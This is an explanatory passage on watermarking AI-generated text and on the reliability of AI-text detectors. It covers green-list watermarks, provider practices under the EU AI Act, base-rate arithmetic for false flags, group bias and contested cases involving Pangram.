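A provider can also raise the total variation (TV) on purpose by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes a model's output recognisable later. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known design. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list in a way that looks random. The model then favours green tokens. A detector that can recreate the lists counts the green tokens in a text and calculates how far the count exceeds what would be expected by chance.

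If half the vocabulary is green, a person who knows nothing of the lists would use about 100 green tokens in a passage of 200. The standard deviation of that count is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

Chance would produce a score this high in about one in 90,000 passages. With the same share of green tokens, a 50-token passage would have a z-score of only 2.1, which chance would produce about once in 60. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the watermarked text has 28 green tokens, where a person would use about nine.

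Watermarking differs from ordinary detection in two ways. The tester can calculate the false positive rate from the watermark's design, without guessing how people write. The method would also still work if models came to write exactly like people, because the watermark's pattern doesn't depend on style.

The companies that mark text use related designs that disturb the model's choices less. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the model normally uses a random number to choose between two equally good words, and the watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. OpenAI's method, textGrain, shifts the model's word probabilities. Fan Xiaoli's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026) gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm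 or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is unchanged, but someone with the right key can find the pattern.

### Who marks text, and what EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a transition period. It seems to have ended on 2 December, which BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives as the date the marking duty takes effect.

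Organisations that publish AI output have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary and sets out practical ways to comply. Around 190 organisations have signed it, by Anthropic's count. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that its drafters agreed with major providers on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts.

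Providers have gone about this differently:

- Anthropic marks text worldwide. The list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* includes Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and many older models, also when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.
- OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would start marking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default, as Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports.
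- Google says that SynthID marks text from the Gemini app and website, according to Search Engine Journal.
- Mistral, a French developer, published its own method on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91% to 95% at an FPR of 0.1%, but publishing a method does not mean that a company's products use it.

Most readers can't check for these marks themselves. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic offers its detector to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations.

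### What watermarks miss

A watermark only helps if the provider uses one. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that every major provider would have to take part, since anyone who wanted to avoid the mark could choose a model without it. The EU's rules have led several of the largest companies to take part, but ChatGPT text from outside the EU still carries no mark by default. Each company also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT, and a full check would need every provider's detector. Even then, a text with no mark could have come from a model that doesn't use one.

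Watermark detection also depends on the length and subject of the text. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia* in which the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice. These detection rates are no better than the 97% that Pangram reached without a watermark, though on different texts.

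Rewriting weakens the mark. According to Fan, OpenAI's detection rate on 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were changed, and to 17% when 25% were changed. Anthropic also warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can leave no detectable mark.

A watermark can also appear in text whose ideas came from a person. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so its translation of a human essay carries the watermark. Proofreading usually adds too few of Claude's words for the detector to find the watermark, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns even proofreading may trigger a detection. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an outsider could learn enough about a green-list watermark to forge it, writing text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the model.

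## How far can a flag on one person's text be trusted?

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know what share of flagged texts were written by people. That share depends on the detector's TPR and FPR and on the base rate, the share of the texts it checks that are machine-written.

### From error rates to a single flag

Suppose a teacher uses ZeroGPT to check 1,000 essays, 200 of which ChatGPT wrote. In the 2023 test by Pegoraro and colleagues, ZeroGPT flagged 45.7% of ChatGPT texts and 7.8% of human ones. At those rates, it would flag about 91 of the ChatGPT essays and 62 of the human ones, so 59% of its flags would be right. If ChatGPT wrote only 10 of the essays, the tool would flag about five of those and 77 human ones. Only about 6% of its flags would then be right, although its error rates are the same.

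The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that a flag is right = (machine texts ÷ human texts) × (TPR ÷ FPR)

For ZeroGPT the last ratio is about 6. For a detector with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 0.01%, close to the best results in the November 2026 test, it is 9,700. The table adds a detector between the two:

| TPR and FPR | Flags that are right if 200 in 1,000 texts are machine-written (%) | Flags that are right if 10 in 1,000 are (%) |
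|---|---|---|
| 45.7% and 7.8% | 59 | 6 |
| 97% and 1% | 96 | 49 |
| 97% and 0.01% | 99.96 | 99 |

People often confuse the FPR with the chance that a flag is wrong. VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, takes Pangram's advertised FPR of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. With the rates in the last row, the chance that a flagged text is human is about 1 in 2,400 when 200 texts in 1,000 are machine-written, and 1 in 100 when 10 are. A flag on a novel published in 2015 is certain to be wrong, however good the detector, because the novel predates large language models.

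### False flags on writing from before ChatGPT

When the base rate is low, how far a flag can be trusted depends heavily on whether the FPR is really 0.01%. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in the November test, but a detector with a slightly higher rate could also have flagged none by chance. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 9,687 texts, that is about 0.03%, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, if 10 in every 1,000 texts were machine-written, 97% of flags would be right. The calculation assumes that the text in question resembles the ones in the test.

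Text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gives a good check, because nearly every flag on it is an error. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, half of them from before ChatGPT was in common use. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. These are the false flags for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 admissions rounds:

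| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged (%) | Applicants with at least one flagged essay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1 | 0.2–0.5 |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5–1.4 |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6 | 4.7–6.8 |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8 | 6.3–11.9 |

Someone who submits five essays has five chances of a false flag, so the rates are several times higher per applicant than per essay. The rates depend even more on which labels count as a flag. In the 2022 round, a university that treated Pangram's "mixed" label as proof of cheating would have wrongly accused nearly one applicant in eight.

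Application essays are also private, so they are unlikely to have been in the detectors' training data. That makes this test better than one on published text, even though its results look less impressive than zero errors in 9,687.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, as the same data show. In 2020 every GPTZero flag was presumably wrong. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the essays, and if its FPR was still at most 0.3%, at most about one flag in 100 was wrong. Admissions officers' suspicions were much weaker evidence. When five of them judged up to 100 essays each, their AUROC was 0.70, measured against GPTZero's verdicts, not known authorship.

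*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged two of them (0.01%), even with "mixed" verdicts counted as flags. A free model from the same company flagged 1,593 of the same pages (7.9%). Visokay and colleagues had set the free model's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. On their full set of early web pages, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A report that "Pangram" flagged a text therefore means little unless it gives the version.

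A second detector can help if it is of a different kind. Among 1.77 million early web pages with English text, the free Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. So on human web text, one detector's false flag did not make the other's more likely, and agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either flag alone. It still isn't proof, since both detectors were wrong about those 5,278 pages.

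### Do the errors fall on particular groups?

An average FPR can hide a higher rate for some writers. This is a concern with detectors that rely on perplexity, because people writing in a second language tend to produce text that a language model can easily predict. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite the best-known evidence, a 2023 paper in which Liang and colleagues showed that several popular detectors of the time were more likely to flag texts by non-native English speakers. Turnitin replied that its detector had a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

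Current commercial detectors seem to do better. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that international applicants, or those who had taken an English test such as TOEFL or IELTS, were wrongly flagged more often. But false flags were so rare that only a large gap would have shown up, and applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most learners.

Chambers and Kelley looked for a similar gap in autistic people's writing. They ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar personal stories. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

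OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about the tools that schools and publishers use now. Membership of a forum is also only a rough sign that someone is autistic. Still, the study shows that a low overall false positive rate can hide a difference between groups. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a current detector.

Unequal treatment can also start with the people who decide whose work to check. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white or Latino teenagers. The survey can't show whether the accusations were false, or whether they came from detectors' errors or teachers' suspicions.

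### Text that a person and a model wrote together

All the rates so far are for people who used no AI, but many people now write part of a text and have a model extend or revise it. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) studied such co-written text in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, using an editor that logged which tokens came from the person and which from the model. Participants wrote one text alone and up to three with models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their collection, AITDNA, has 362 texts by 99 people, and 74% of the texts are co-written.

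Dycke and colleagues counted a text as AI if the model had supplied at least half of its tokens, and as human otherwise. Any verdict other than "human" counted as a flag. By these rules, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the texts counted as human, and GPTZero 11.5%. Both rates were far higher than on the application essays.

These figures count some texts with AI wording as human, so someone who used no AI did not necessarily have a 15.5% chance of a false flag. The paper's scores imply that 148 texts counted as human. People wrote 95 of those alone, and the other 53 were co-written texts in which the model had supplied less than half the tokens. Pangram flagged 23 of the 148 and GPTZero flagged 17, and all of those flags could have fallen on the co-written texts. Flagging a co-written text would be correct under a rule that bans AI altogether, but it would be a false accusation under a rule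 that allows some AI wording.

Detectors are a poor guide to whether a writer's use of AI was allowed. Dycke and colleagues also tested a rule that permitted AI sentences only if the writer had asked the model to polish the language. Pangram flagged 60.1% of the sentences that complied with this rule, a group that includes sentences with no AI wording. A detector analyzes only the finished text, which doesn't show what the writer asked the model to do.

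Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two people from Pangram Labs, acknowledge a similar limit. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, they ran the company's detector, Pangram, on 186,507 newspaper articles, and it labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and about 4% mixed. They write that they cannot infer what part AI played in a mixed article, and they decline to say who or what wrote any particular article.

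That caution makes sense even if the false positive rate is very low. At 0.08%, the higher of the two overall rates that Russell and colleagues cite, about 150 of the roughly 9,800 articles labelled AI-generated would be false positives. This would barely change the estimate for newspapers as a whole, but nobody could tell from the labels which journalists had been wrongly flagged.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

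In October 2026 a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The author denies using AI, and the prize put the story under review. Visokay and colleagues, writing before anyone had reached a conclusion, mention the case as a warning against treating a detector's output as a finding about authorship.

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) responded to the case by criticising how Pangram Labs presents its results. One of the company's web pages reports only missed AI text (two of 1,000 outputs from Gemini 3.8 Flash), and another reports only false positives (none in 25,996 student essays). Bender objects that a reader needs both rates. Her criticism of those pages is fair, but it doesn't apply to the November test, which was published after her post and measured both rates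 for the same version of Pangram.

Bender is also suspicious of the zero, because in her field a perfect score usually means that something is wrong with the test, for example that the test texts were also in the training data. The results on the application essays are better evidence against this than the company's own figures, because Pangram is unlikely to have trained on those essays. It made only a few mistakes on them.

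She also criticizes a Pangram Labs headline announcing that AI is writing prize-winning fiction, which was supported only by Pangram's scores for particular stories. Citing a detector's verdict again can't confirm it when a story is disputed. A low FPR does make a flag strong evidence if the rate holds for the kind of text in question, but there is less evidence that it holds for literary prose than for essays or web pages. Pangram flagged none of the 495 passages by well-known writers in Epoch AI's test, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

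In a test by a blogger called Cremieux, Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the magazine *The Pan African Review* had published before 2024. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, cites this test against the argument that detectors are biased against African writers because schools taught them careful, grammatical English. If they were, Pangram should also flag African writing from before ChatGPT. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained the detector on the magazine.

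Zero flags in 150 articles is good evidence against a large bias, at least for this magazine's writers. But by the same 3/n rule, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%, 200 times the advertised rate. Whitcomb also ran Pangram on about 80,000 words of his own, mostly two unpublished novels from years before ChatGPT, and got no flags. The novels can't have been in the training data, but they are both by one writer.

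Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, writes that he knows of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors. He dismisses the 2023 finding on non-native writers as out of date, partly because he believes GPTZero did not exist then, but the Darmstadt team tested it in April of that year. He is right that detectors have changed since then, but a lack of research showing bias is weaker evidence than studies that tested for it and found none.

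### Writers who say a detector was wrong

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter who sent a prospective client a writing sample and heard back that several detectors had flagged it. She says she wrote it all herself. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, but the writer believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas so that her prose will look human.

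Outsiders can rarely check such accounts, but the truth is clear in one of NPR's examples. In late 2022 a science blogger ran excerpts from her own 2019 book through a detector, which labeled one passage machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that one possible explanation is that language models predict text from their own training data unusually well. A perplexity detector can therefore mistake published work for machine writing, while a classifier trained on the same work with the label "human" would probably clear it.

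Spero told NPR that Pangram can make mistakes, particularly when there is little text to judge. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the passage chosen. After a reader accused him of using AI, he confirmed that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written. It labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, and gave both results with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human too. He says he used no AI, but the results contradict each other even if he did. Testing an essay piece by piece and reporting only the flagged piece also gives the detector many more chances to be wrong.

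A few well-documented false flags would not show that a detector's FPR is high. At a rate of 0.01%, a detector that checked ten million human texts would wrongly flag 1,000 of them, and the people affected would have good reason to speak up. For the same reason, a low FPR does not disprove any one person's claim to have been wrongly flagged.

The Pan African Review, the magazine from Cremieux's test, published an essay arguing that accused writers should get transparent evidence, human review and a chance to respond (*AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial*). Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that detectors could help overwhelmed editors if the editors check the results, but that a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting without accusing protects the writer's reputation, but a wrongly flagged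 writer still loses the sale and may never learn why.
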